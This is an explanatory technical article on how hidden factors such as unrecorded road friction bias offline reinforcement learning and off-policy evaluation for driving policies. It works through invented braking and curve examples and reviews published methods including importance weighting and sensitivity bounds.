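# Hidden environmental factors and the shift from offline data to online use: driving on roads of unknown slipperiness

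## What the logs leave out when the road is slippery

A computer can learn to drive from recordings of earlier driving. It learns a *policy*, which is a rule that takes in the car's sensor readings and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a brake command. A policy can do well on the recordings and then fail on the road. One common cause is that the recordings leave out something that affected the outcomes. For example, whether a car stops in time depends heavily on how slippery the road is, yet few driving datasets include this information.

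When a car approaches a stopped vehicle, its *state* at any instant is whatever matters for what happens next, such as its speed and the gap ahead. Its *action* is how hard it brakes. The *reward* is the designer's score for the result, perhaps with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for a stop that throws the passengers forward. Braking puts the car in a new state, but the same braking need not always have the same effect. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′|s,a), therefore give the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out the problem in these terms in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with the goal of finding the policy that collects the most reward on average.

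Normally a program that learns from rewards tries things, observes the results and adjusts. Nobody wants that on a public road. The alternative is *offline data*, or logs: a fixed record of past driving to which the learner can add nothing. Some other driver, human or program, produced it. Levine and colleagues call that driver's rule the behaviour policy; *logging driver* is a plainer name for whoever was at the wheel. *Online* use begins when the learned policy starts to act and its actions have consequences. (Many papers keep the word "online" for learning from data that the policy gathers itself, which is narrower.)

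### Tyre friction

The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest force that the road can supply to a tyre divided by the load pressing the tyre down. It belongs to the pair of tyre and road, so a worn tyre can lower it as rain can. On a level road the load on all four tyres together is the car's weight, mg, where m is its mass and g = 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. The tyres can therefore push the car with a force of at most μmg. Divide by the mass and the limit on total acceleration is

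a ≤ μg.

Braking and cornering share the tires' available grip, so the limit applies to the car's total acceleration, √(a_x² + a_y²), where a_x is the acceleration along the car and a_y the acceleration across it.

A car that brakes at the limit from speed v travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, not counting the driver's reaction time. A car going round a curve of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, so it can hold the curve only up to a speed of √(μgR). For a curve with a 50-metre radius, this limit is about 71 km/h at μ = 0.8 and about 36 km/h at μ = 0.2. Reducing the grip to a quarter halves the maximum speed in the curve and makes the stopping distance from a given speed four times as long.

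The shared limit makes slippery curves worse than either formula suggests by itself. At 30 km/h in that curve, the car needs 1.39 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay on its line. With μ = 0.8, the tyres have about 7.7 m/s² left for braking. With μ = 0.2, they have about 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking, and a driver who brakes harder will slide.

In a simulator without this limit, cars learn maneuvers that no real car can perform. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that their simulated cars at first took sharp curves at impossible speeds. They then capped the acceleration at μg, drew μ for each car at random between 0.7 and 1.3, and left it out of the car's observations. With the cap, a car that enters a turn too fast runs wide. Even the lowest μ in their range is well above that of snow.

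Published values of μ vary, and many of those in driving research were chosen for simulations. For dry asphalt, the braking simulation in *Tire Slip H∞ Control for Optimal Braking Depending on Road Condition* assumes 1.00, and *SceneFactory* (2026), a paper on a driving simulator, uses 1.1. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system that edits weather into driving videos, starts from tyre curves whose calculated peaks are about 1.17 on dry asphalt, 0.80 on wet asphalt and 0.19 on snow. The snow value is close to the 0.20 in the braking simulation.

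The friction values disagree most for wet roads. *SceneFactory* gives 0.86 under half a millimetre of water, while the braking simulation gives 0.40, but for wet cobblestones. *Design of Lightweight Driver-Assistance System for Safe Driving in Electric Vehicles* gives about 0.7 for normal weather and 0.4 for a wet road. *A simulation based large bus side slip and rollover threshold study* does use a measured value, taken with a pendulum instrument, of roughly 0.5 in rain, half the dry value.

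The nearest figure for ice comes from an optical road sensor in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023). The sensor measures the amount of snow, ice and water on the road, and the manufacturer's software converts this into a "grip factor" between 0.09 and 0.82. The 0.09 gives some idea of how slippery ice can get, but it is the bottom of the instrument's scale, not a measurement made by sliding a tyre. Wallman and Åström, in *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, report that every country has its own instruments and that their values are not directly comparable. So 0.8 for a good road and 0.2 for a snowy one are reasonable round numbers, but a second decimal place would add very little information.

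### Why driving logs seldom contain μ

A log contains what sensors measure, and no ordinary car sensor measures the friction coefficient μ. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) lists what most modern cars have: satellite positioning, accelerometers and a yaw-rate sensor, wheel speeds, engine torque and steering angle. From these an engineer can work out how much force the tyres used, but not necessarily how much they could have used.

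Suppose a log shows a car braking at 2 m/s². That requires a friction coefficient of about 0.2, so the road had at least that much. The same deceleration might have happened on packed snow at the limit of grip or on dry asphalt with most of its grip unused. The force used equals the force available only when a tyre reaches its limit, which people who drive normally try hard to avoid.

There are ways around this, but they have limits. When a tyre transmits force, the wheel turns slightly faster or slower than the road passes beneath it, and engineers call the difference *slip*. Some estimators infer μ from how force grows with small slips. Ojala notes that the measurement tends to be noisy and the relation does not hold on every surface. His own method computes μ only at moments when slip exceeds a threshold, then interpolates along the rest of the route. It outperformed common real-time estimators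 in a simulation, but it would not work on a log with no high-slip moments, because it would have no values to interpolate between.

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates friction more simply, by applying Newton's second law to the measured accelerations and keeping the largest ratio of force to load seen without slip. This makes sense for a racing car, which spends much of its time near the limit of grip. Applied to a commuter's log, the same method gives only a lower bound on friction.

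*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as more than 100,000 real driving scenes with road users' paths and detailed road geometry. But to get data on how a car behaves on asphalt and on ice, the researchers had a human driver record eight hours in a simulator. Chen and colleagues say that friction and slip are hard to get from ordinary driving datasets, and that emergency braking on wet or snowy roads is costly and possibly dangerous to record at scale.

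Some datasets include grip values, but most of them needed special equipment to collect. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (2025) uses 37 hours of Finnish driving from a car that carried a road-weather sensor. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024) pairs 48,791 roadside camera images with readings from optical sensors at weather stations. Neither dataset includes tyre forces at the limit of grip. *Road Friction Estimation for Connected Vehicles using Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes an exception, a fleet of connected Volvo cars in Gothenburg. The cars logged a friction estimate computed from wheel slip, a rating of that estimate's quality, wiper speed and air temperature. Wiper speed and air temperature are each a *proxy*, a recorded but imperfect sign of the thing one wants to know.

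Logs can also have gaps for reasons other than physics. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) mentions privacy rules, data pipelines whose recorded features keep changing, and unrecorded expert knowledge.

### How a missing factor changes the odds

Call the missing quantity u, the *hidden factor*. In the running case u is μ. Let e stand for the setting, either the offline data or online use. The rules of probability then give

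P_e(s′|s,a) = Σ_u P(s′|s,a,u) · P_e(u|s,a).

The left side of the equation is how often action a in state s led to s′, which a learner can estimate when u is missing. The right side splits this into two parts. The first, P(s′|s,a,u), is the physics, which gives the probability of each next state when the friction is known. It has no subscript e because a tyre on snow follows the same physical laws in the logged drives as in later ones. The second, P_e(u|s,a), is the mix of road conditions among all the moments with this state and action, such as the share that were on snow. This mix depends on the setting. Tennenholtz and colleagues build their analysis on the same structure, with one transition law and two distributions of the hidden context, one behind the expert's data and one for the online environment.

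Some invented numbers show how much the two settings can differ. A car approaching the 50-metre curve at 50 km/h needs a μ of about 0.39 to hold the curve at that speed, so if it keeps its speed it gets round when μ is 0.8 and slides off when μ is 0.2. Out of 1,000 logged approaches, 700 were on a good surface and 300 on a slippery one. The drivers could feel the difference, so they kept their speed in 630 of the 700 good cases but only 15 of the 300 slippery ones. The log therefore contains 645 records of "kept speed", of which 15 (2.3%) ended in a slide, and a learner could easily infer that keeping speed is a small risk.

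If a policy that cannot sense grip acts on that estimate and keeps its speed every time, it slides in 300 of 1,000 approaches, or 30%, even though the curve, the tyres and the weather are the same. The logging drivers used their knowledge of the grip to decide whether to slow down, so keeping speed was a sign of a good road. It no longer is when the policy keeps its speed on every road. The same thing can happen with braking distances behind a stopped car.

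The roads can also differ. In a colder town, where 600 of every 1,000 approaches are slippery, the policy slides in 60% of all approaches. This second change would cause harm even if the logging drivers had known as little about grip as the policy does, because their log would have shown a slide rate of 30%.

Wallman and Åström report that drivers respond to signs of a slippery road, adjusting to the weather, the look of the road, the sound of the tyres and the feel of the car sliding. When a hidden factor influences both the logged action and its outcome, statisticians call this *confounding*. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a driving example in which the human demonstrator reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the learner's data contain the positions and speeds of other cars and no tail lights.

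Their condition for avoiding the problem is observation-equivalence, which means that the logging driver and the learned policy act on the same observations. The action then adds no information about u beyond what the record already contains, so P_e(u|s,a) reduces to P_e(u|s). A program that learns from its own driving meets the condition automatically, because its actions depended only on what it observed. A program that learns from human drivers usually does not, because drivers also act on what they feel through the seat, which no log records.

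### Four meanings of "distribution shift"

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several different mismatches between logged data and online use. The distinction matters because the obvious remedy, collecting more of the same logs, works for only one of them.

*Coverage shift* occurs when the learned policy reaches states or takes actions that are rare in the logs, perhaps by braking later than the logging drivers usually did, so it has little data for its predictions there. This can happen even when the physics and the roads stay the same. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, show the effect on a simulated running robot. They trained a policy on logs and then let it continue learning from its new experience alone. Its average score fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 because it misjudged how good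 actions were in unfamiliar situations and then learned from those wrong estimates. More logs help with this problem only if the logging drivers at least occasionally do what the policy does, such as braking that late.

The curve is an example of a *changed mix of the hidden factor*, and more logs of the same kind would not help. A million approaches instead of a thousand would give a very precise estimate of the 2.3%, but the policy would still slide 30% of the time. Logs from the roads where the policy will drive would account for the colder town, but not for the knowledge that the human drivers used in choosing their actions. Accounting for that knowledge requires recording grip or a good proxy for it, or gathering data from a driver who acts only on what the policy will observe. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that if the logs contain no icy roads, nobody can work out from them what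 the expert would have done on ice.

With *changed physics*, P(s′|s,a,u) is different, so the same command on the same surface has another effect, say because the new car has weaker brakes. More logs from the old car would not show how the new one responds. Sisask and colleagues had this problem when they moved their policies to CARLA, another driving simulator, where steering and acceleration respond in a more complicated way. The policies failed there until the team varied the strength of both responses by up to 10% either way during training, without showing the policy the values.

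Whether a shift counts as a changed mix or changed physics depends partly on how u is defined. If u includes brake strength, a car with weaker brakes is just a different draw of u, and the physics is fixed again. The practical question is whether the logs contain any cars with weak brakes. Many papers call both cases *dynamics shift*, a difference in P_e(s′|s,a) between logs and use, and the methods that correct for it often work from that difference without identifying its cause.

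*Changed sensors* alter the policy's inputs while the road and the car stay the same. A camera may sit lower than it did on the logging cars, or a new wheel-speed sensor may read 3% high, so a familiar situation produces unfamiliar inputs. More logs from the old sensors won't help, but a modest number from the new ones might, especially if engineers can run both sets on the same car for a while and work out how to convert between their readings.

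A bad result on the road can have several causes. If a policy slides in 30% of approaches instead of the 2.3% expected from the log, the winter may have been harsher, the logging drivers may have felt the ice, the new car may have worse tyres, or its speed sensor may read low. All four produce the same figure, so without some record of grip it is hard to tell which to fix.

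## Worked example: braking when the logs do not record grip

The physics in this example is real, but the other numbers are invented. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The road is either dry (μ = 0.8) or slippery (μ = 0.3). The car can brake late, 35 m before the obstacle, or early, 80 m before it. It needs at least 25.5 m to stop on the dry road and 68.0 m on the slippery one, so early braking always works and late braking works only on the dry road. On the slippery road, a car that brakes late hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 35) ≈ 13.9 m/s (50 km/h).

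(At μ = 0.2, the round number for snow, the car would need 102 m and early braking would fail too. A value of 0.3 keeps one option that is always safe.)

A late stop earns 10 points and a crash earns −100. An early stop earns 8, say, because it holds up the traffic behind. The log covers 1,000 approaches, 100 of them slippery. It records the speed, the distance, the braking point and whether the car hit the obstacle, but not μ. The driver in the log could see the surface, and braked late on 90% of the dry approaches but only 5% of the slippery ones.

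| | Dry | Slippery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked late | 810 | 5 (all crashed) | 815 |
| Braked early | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The learner has only the right-hand column and the five crashes. Real drivers crash far less often than five times in a thousand stops, but these numbers are easy to follow.

### From 9.3 points to −1, and then to −34

Of the 815 late-braking records, 5 come from slippery roads, so P(slippery | late) = 5/815, or about 0.6%. The average reward for late braking in the log is (810 × 10 − 5 × 100)/815 ≈ 9.3. Early braking averages exactly 8. A learner that compares the two averages will choose to brake late every time.

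On the same roads, 10% of approaches are slippery, and a car following that policy crashes on every slippery approach. The policy's true value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, consider a driver who brakes for icy roads that the car's sensor misses, and they give a formula for each of the two situations. Here ν(a|s,u) is the probability that the logging driver takes action a when the hidden factor is u:

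in the logs: P(s′|s,a) = Σ_u P(s′|s,a,u) · P(u|s) · ν(a|s,u) / Σ_u P(u|s) · ν(a|s,u)

in use: P(s′|s,do(a)) = Σ_u P(s′|s,a,u) · P(u|s).

The notation do(a) means that the policy takes action a whatever the value of u. For late braking, the first formula gives the slippery road a weight of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the dry road a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the slippery share is 0.005 / 0.815, or about 0.6%. Without the ν terms, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 again, and the slippery share is 10%.

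The logging driver averaged 9.1 points per approach over the whole log, and a driver who never misjudged the surface would average 9.8. A policy that cannot see the surface can average at most 8 on these roads, by always braking early. The learner's 9.3 is therefore higher than the logging driver's average and well above what such a policy could achieve.

*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives a similar two-action problem in which one action is better under both values of the hidden factor. Averaged over those values, the better action has a success rate of 5/12 and the worse one 5/18. In the logs, however, the better action succeeds only 1/4 of the time and the worse one 1/3, because the logging agent used the better action only in the harder condition. A learner therefore chooses the wrong action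 if the hidden factor is missing from the data, even though knowing the factor would not change which action is right.

Now suppose we use the policy in a colder place, where 40% of approaches are slippery. Always braking late is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34 there. The total fall, from 9.3 to −34, is about 43 points. Confounding accounts for the first 10 (9.3 to −1) and the changed mix of roads for the other 33 (−1 to −34).

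That split depends on the order of the steps. If the same logging driver had collected the data in the colder place, the log would hold 540 late stops on dry roads and 20 crashes on slippery ones, and late braking would average 6.1. In this order, the changed mix accounts for 3 points of the drop and confounding for 40. The first order is more useful in practice because its middle figure, −1, is what engineers would measure if they tried the policy on the roads where the logs came from. In the second order, the learner would correctly choose to brake early, since 6.1 is less than 8, even though its estimate for late braking would be 40 points too high.

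The two errors need different remedies. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) treats them as separate problems that can occur together. Its method combines several datasets from different settings with extra variables, such as proxies, that carry information about the hidden factor, so a single braking log like this one would not be enough. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which methods designed for unfamiliar states have no effect on confounding. The expert knows which way it is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. The imitator makes just one decision, so errors cannot build up over time, and the data cover the situations it will meet, but it can still fail when the wind changes.

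### Why a larger log does not help

As in the curve example, more logs make the estimate more precise but do not correct it. The estimate of 9.3 has a standard error of about 0.3 points with 1,000 approaches and about 0.01 points with a million.

Many offline methods compensate for sparse data by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. That does little here, because late braking is the most common action. Its estimated value from the small log, minus two standard errors, is 8.7, which is still above 8. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that state values from one such method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), cannot deal with hidden confounders, and that adding good-quality offline data does not help.

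Linial and colleagues took datasets of a simulated running robot, removed a variable that the logging policy had used, and trained several methods on what was left. They scored each result from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). One dataset came from a mediocre policy, and another was twice as large and included optimal runs. With an important variable missing, three methods did worse on the larger dataset: MOPO fell from 29.4 to 2.9, H2O from 34.5 to 18.7 and HyMOPO from 35.2 to 27.0. But two methods that learn no model of the robot's motion did better, with TD3-BC rising from 46.1 to 74.3 and IQL from 46.5 to 64.0. So more data can produce a better policy even when a hidden factor biases the data. Removing a variable also takes away useful information, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the bias. Each average comes from only three runs.

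The braking log has a more basic limit, because a different world could have produced the same records. Suppose only 0.6% of approaches are slippery in this second world, and the driver cannot see the surface but brakes late 81.5% of the time out of habit. The log would again contain about 815 late records with 5 crashes and 185 early records with none. The early stops would also look the same, because a car that starts braking 80 m out needs only 2.5 m/s², which both surfaces can supply. Yet always braking late is worth 9.3 in the second world and −1 in the first. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that two environments can produce logs with identical distributions while a new policy has different values in them, and that the possible gap grows with the number of steps. Unless something outside the log limits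 how strongly the driver's choices depended on the surface, no method can determine from the log which world produced it.

### How rare slippery roads must be

If a fraction p of approaches are slippery, always braking late scores an average of 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p points. This equals the 8 points for early braking when p = 2/110, or about 1.8%. A policy that has no information about grip should brake late only where fewer than about 1.8% of approaches are slippery.

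The learner goes wrong because its estimate of 0.6% is below that threshold, while the true value of 10% is far above it. An estimate can be badly biased without doing harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true value.

Whether the crash rate in the log reaches the threshold depends on how careful the driver was. If the driver had braked late on 15% of slippery approaches instead of 5%, the log would contain 15 crashes among 825 late records, or about 1.8%, and the two actions would look equally good. Above 15%, the learner would choose early braking. A more careful driver leaves fewer crashes in the log, which can lead a learner that doesn't know the driver was being careful to choose late braking when it is dangerous.

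Raising the penalty to −1,000 per crash lowers the logged value of late braking to 3.8, so the learner brakes early. This works only because the log contains five crashes. If the driver had always braked early on slippery roads, every late-braking record would be a successful stop, and their average would be 10 whatever the penalty.

### If the logging driver cannot see the surface

If the logging driver instead brakes late on a random half of all approaches, whatever the surface, the log has 450 late stops on dry roads and 50 late crashes on slippery ones. Late braking then averages (4,500 − 5,000)/500 = −1, which is correct. This driver and the policy act on the same observations, which is Schulte and Poupart's condition for avoiding confounding.

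Linial and colleagues point out that the standard robot datasets they built their tests on contain, by construction, no hidden confounding, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method will work on logs from human drivers.

When the driver cannot see the surface, only a change in the mix of roads can mislead the learner. Some changes are harmless. Moving from 10% slippery roads to 40% lowers the value of late braking from −1 to −34, but the learner had already chosen early braking, which still earns 8. A change does harm if the log comes from a place where only 1% of approaches are slippery. Late braking is worth 8.9 there and is the right choice, but the same policy earns −1 in a place with 10% slippery roads, which is above the 1.8% threshold where early braking becomes better. Similar changes occur outside driving. *Streetwise Agents* (Soni, Das and colleagues, 2024) studies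 video calls in which network disturbances absent from the logs disrupt the policy after release.

### When the road stays slippery for the whole trip

The example so far has had one decision per approach. A real trip has many decisions, and a road that was slippery at the last junction is probably slippery at the next one. This correlation causes a separate problem, even when the driver who produced the logs cannot see the surface.

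Most methods for learning from logs rely on the *Markov assumption* that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the surface changed at random before every stop, the assumption would hold, because an earlier stop would carry no information about the next one. Wang and colleagues analyse a version of this case, in which the hidden factor is redrawn at each step with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Kausik and colleagues call such factors memoryless, and contrast them with "global" factors, which stay fixed for a whole episode. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, assume a fixed factor, and their motivating example is ice that drivers know about from the weather forecast.

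Suppose each trip has two stops, 10% of trips are slippery throughout, and a crash ends the trip. The logging driver tosses a coin at each stop to decide whether to brake early or late. In 1,000 trips, 500 brake late at the first stop, and the 50 of those on slippery roads crash. The other 950 reach the second stop, where 475 brake late and 25 of them crash, a rate of 5.3%.

All 475 cars were in the same recorded state, 35 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, but their chances of crashing differed. None of the 225 that had also braked late at the first stop crashed, because a car that survives a late stop must be on a dry road. Of the 250 that had braked early, 25 (10%) crashed. An early stop is gentle enough to work on either surface, so surviving one gives no information about grip.

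*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) is a standard way to estimate a policy's value from logs. It works backwards from the last step, using the average outcome for each state and action. If the state contains only speed, distance and which stop it is, FQE applies the 5.3% to every late stop at the second obstacle, which gives each one an estimated value of 10 − 110 × 0.053 ≈ 4.2 points.

For a policy that always brakes late, the estimate is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 4.2 ≈ 2.8. The true value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because every car that reaches the second stop under this policy is on a dry road. For a policy that brakes early and then late, the estimate is 8 + 4.2 = 12.2 and the true value is 8 − 1 = 7. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, even though the driver chose by coin toss and so did not confound the data.

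The error can get much worse over longer trips. Kausik and colleagues construct a case in which the true value grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the FQE estimate grows only with the logarithm of that number, even with unlimited data. Their logging policy ignores the hidden factor, and the policy under evaluation is never more than twice as likely as the logging policy to take any action. Always braking late meets this limit in our example because the coin-tossing driver brakes late half the time.

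Adding the first braking point to the state fixes the two-stop example. The learner then estimates separate crash rates of 0% and 10%, and both are correct. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) recommends a general version of this fix, combining measurements from several decision points until the Markov assumption holds, and notes that the assumption can be tested with the data. It also requires that no unmeasured factor influenced the logged actions. Adding history does not guarantee this, because a driver may respond to visible ice ahead that the car's earlier stops did not reveal.

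### Published driving tasks

*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) distinguishes what the driver perceives, what the sensors record and what the trained agent perceives during testing. It says that most offline methods assume all three are the same. In the main braking example, the driver perceives the grip, but the log does not record it and the policy does not observe it. Several published tasks are similar, but they differ in what is hidden or who can observe it.

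The closest driving task is in *Learning without Knowing* (2021), where an expert who knows a race track provides data for an autopilot that perceives only the part near the car. The hidden factor is whether the track is straight or curved, which the simulator draws at random once per episode, with a 70% chance of one type. The dataset comes from 300 runs of the expert policies. As in the braking example, the expert acts on something the data omit. But track shape is easier to detect than grip, because on-board sensors can pick up a bend as the car reaches it, whereas a gentle stop feels much the same on dry and slippery roads.

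*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) uses friction as an example of a hidden factor. In its example, friction changes slowly, and the expert driver estimates it largely from wheel slip at the previous moment. This is more realistic than assuming the driver always sees the surface correctly. It also means that if the car records wheel slip, the learner has some of the information the driver used.

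Tennenholtz and colleagues study a setting where the hidden factor is missing from the expert's data but visible to the learner online. In a braking version, the new car would have a grip sensor, but the old logs would come from cars without one. The new car could brake early whenever the sensor detected ice, but it would still not know which of the old trips had been icy. Their experiments are on dressing assistance and recommender systems.

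Other tasks vary friction without hiding it from a log. Linial and colleagues include a robot simulator with friction at 0.3 times its usual value, but this makes the simulator inaccurate, not the logs. Their highway task changes the number of vehicles between training and testing. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) uses a control task with no human driver to copy, in which a rover has to hold a speed of 0.5 m/s while its wheels slip by an amount it cannot observe. The policy therefore has to work from its recent actions and their results.

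*SceneFactory* compares a driving policy that receives weather information with one that does not, both trained in simulation. On a moderately wet road, they reached their goals about equally often, in 77.9% and 78.0% of cases. But from dry to wet, the peak braking needed to avoid a crash during a drive fell on average from 37.1 to 27.8 m/s² for the policy with weather information and rose from 50.2 to 58.7 m/s² for the other. All four figures are far above what tyres can deliver, so they describe situations in which braking could no longer prevent a crash. The policy with weather information was also trained on wet roads, while the other was trained only on dry ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from the information itself.

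Researchers could run the missing test in the same simulator. They could record the weather-aware policy on a mixture of dry and wet roads, delete the weather and friction from the recordings, and train a new policy on what remained. Since they would know the true friction for every approach, they could measure the effect of confounding separately from the effect of the changed mix of dry and wet roads.

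## Judging from logs how a policy would do

*Off-policy evaluation* uses logs from a different driver to estimate how well a policy will do before it drives anywhere. The evaluator has the same records as the learner, so a factor missing from them can mislead both. If a policy brakes late because the learner calculated from the log that late braking earns 9.3 points, it will pass any test that computes the same figure from that log.

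### Reweighting the logged outcomes

*Importance weighting* is the simplest method. The evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action by the probability that the logging driver would, multiplies the logged outcome by this ratio, and averages the results over the log. This gives more weight to actions that the new policy is more likely to choose than the driver was, and none to actions it would never choose.

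In the braking example, the driver braked late on 815 of 1,000 approaches. For a policy that always brakes late, each late stop gets a weight of 1/0.815, or about 1.23, and each early stop gets 0. The estimate is 9.3, but the true value is −1. If the log recorded the surface, the weights would be 1/0.9 for a late stop on a dry road and 1/0.05 = 20 for one on a slippery road. The estimate would then be correct, at (810 × 10/0.9 − 5 × 100 × 20)/1,000 = −1. It would still depend on just five crashes, and one more crash in the log would lower it by 2 points.

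The method can be badly wrong and still pass a check that compares its estimate for the logging driver's own habits with the driver's actual score. Here the estimate is 0.815 × 9.3 + 0.185 × 8 ≈ 9.1, which is exactly what the driver scored, even though the estimate for late braking is wrong by 10 points.

On a trip with several decisions, importance weighting multiplies together the weights of the individual decisions. This works well on a road that stays slippery throughout, if the driver cannot see the surface. In the two-stop example with the coin-tossing driver, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave 2.8 for always braking late and 12.2 for braking early and then late. Importance weighting gives the true values, 8 and 7, because it weights each trip as a whole. Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, points out this exception. The method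 needs many trips, though, because with ten coin-toss stops only about one trip in 1,000 would match a given sequence of choices.

All of this assumes that no unrecorded factor affected both the logged driver's choices and the outcome. Statisticians call this *sequential ignorability*. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that the assumption almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the logged decisions.

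*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) gives a driving example. Suppose a car learns from cameras mounted over intersections, and tired drivers drive more slowly than alert ones but have more accidents. The cameras don't record tiredness, so fast driving is associated with fewer accidents in the footage, and an evaluator could score a policy highly because it drives fast.

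### Earlier and later observations as clues

Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that an evaluator can sometimes correct for a hidden state without observing it. An observation before a decision and another after it each give imperfect information about the hidden state. For each action, the evaluator uses how the two observations vary together in the logs to compute weights that cancel the hidden state's influence. The resulting estimate is exact with unlimited data.

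For each action, the method requires an invertible matrix that gives the probability of every current observation given every previous one. This means different previous observations must lead to different predictions, and no prediction may be a blend of the others. There must also be at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

Suppose cars log a wheel-slip warning at 60% of stops on slippery roads and 5% on dry ones, and 10% of trips are slippery throughout. (These numbers are invented and ignore the choice of braking point.) The chance of a warning at the next stop is then 36% after a stop with a warning and 7% after a stop without one. These probabilities differ, so the matrix is invertible. If the surface changed at random before every stop, both would be 10.5% and the method would fail. Lasting ice therefore helps this method, although it caused FQE's error.

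Our braking log contains no such warning, and a gentle early stop looks the same on both surfaces. Even with a warning, if the predictions differ only slightly, inverting the matrix magnifies any error in them. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a version of the method that keeps the matrices small by separating recorded variables from hidden ones, using ten million simulated medical histories of only four steps each. In a typical setting, its estimates held steady as confounding increased, while those from importance weighting drifted until they ranked the worse policy first. They also searched for unfavourable settings, and found one where a nearly non-invertible matrix made their estimates noisy and another where importance weighting was unbiased despite the confounding.

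### Limiting how much the driver knew

Without usable clues in the log, the evaluator can still ask how wrong the estimate might be. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the driver, and then computes the worst value consistent with the logs. The limit is a number Γ (gamma), at least 1. In the version that Bruns-Smith uses, the odds of an action given the hidden factor differ from its overall odds by at most a factor of Γ:

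1/Γ ≤ [ν(a|s,u)/(1 − ν(a|s,u))] / [ν(a|s)/(1 − ν(a|s))] ≤ Γ.

Here ν(a|s,u) is the logging driver's rule, as before, and ν(a|s) is its average over u, which we can estimate from the log. If Γ = 1, the driver ignored the hidden factor.

The braking driver's overall odds of braking late are 0.815/0.185, or about 4.4. On a slippery road they are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The ratio is about 84, so the assumption holds for this driver only if Γ is at least that large.

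Other papers define Γ differently. Namkoong and colleagues use the ratio of the odds under two values of the hidden factor. The odds on a dry road are 9, so the same driver has a Γ of 171 on their scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the definition that uses overall odds to the statistician Tan, and the one that uses two values to the statistician Rosenbaum. Anyone who takes a Γ from a paper needs to check which definition it uses.

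To get from Γ to a worst case, consider what a logged crash represents. If the driver hardly ever braked late on ice, each late stop on ice stands for many icy approaches where the driver braked early. Its proper weight is ν(a|s)/ν(a|s,u), and the limit on the odds keeps this to at most ν(a|s) + Γ(1 − ν(a|s)). For late braking that comes to 0.815 + 0.185Γ. The weights must average 1 over all late-braking records, so any weight added to the crashes comes off the successful stops. The worst possible crash rate is then

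(5/815) × (0.815 + 0.185Γ),

and since a crash costs 110 points more than a late stop, the worst average is about 9.45 − 0.125Γ points.

| Γ | Worst-case crash rate if every car brakes late | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 8.8 |
| 11.6 | 1.8% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 6.2% | 3.2 |
| 83.7 | 10% | −1.0 |
| no limit | 19% | −10.9 |

Early braking is worth 8 at every Γ, because every early stop in the log ended the same way. So the preference for late braking disappears at a Γ of about 12, and the range for late braking includes its true value of −1 only when Γ is at least about 84. On Namkoong and colleagues' scale, these thresholds are about 12 and 171.

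Requiring the weights to average 1 makes the bound much less conservative. Bruns-Smith also gives a cruder bound without this requirement, which assigns every crash its largest weight and every success its smallest, but he considers it too conservative to use. On the braking log, the cruder bound would lead us to abandon late braking at a Γ of only 2.6.

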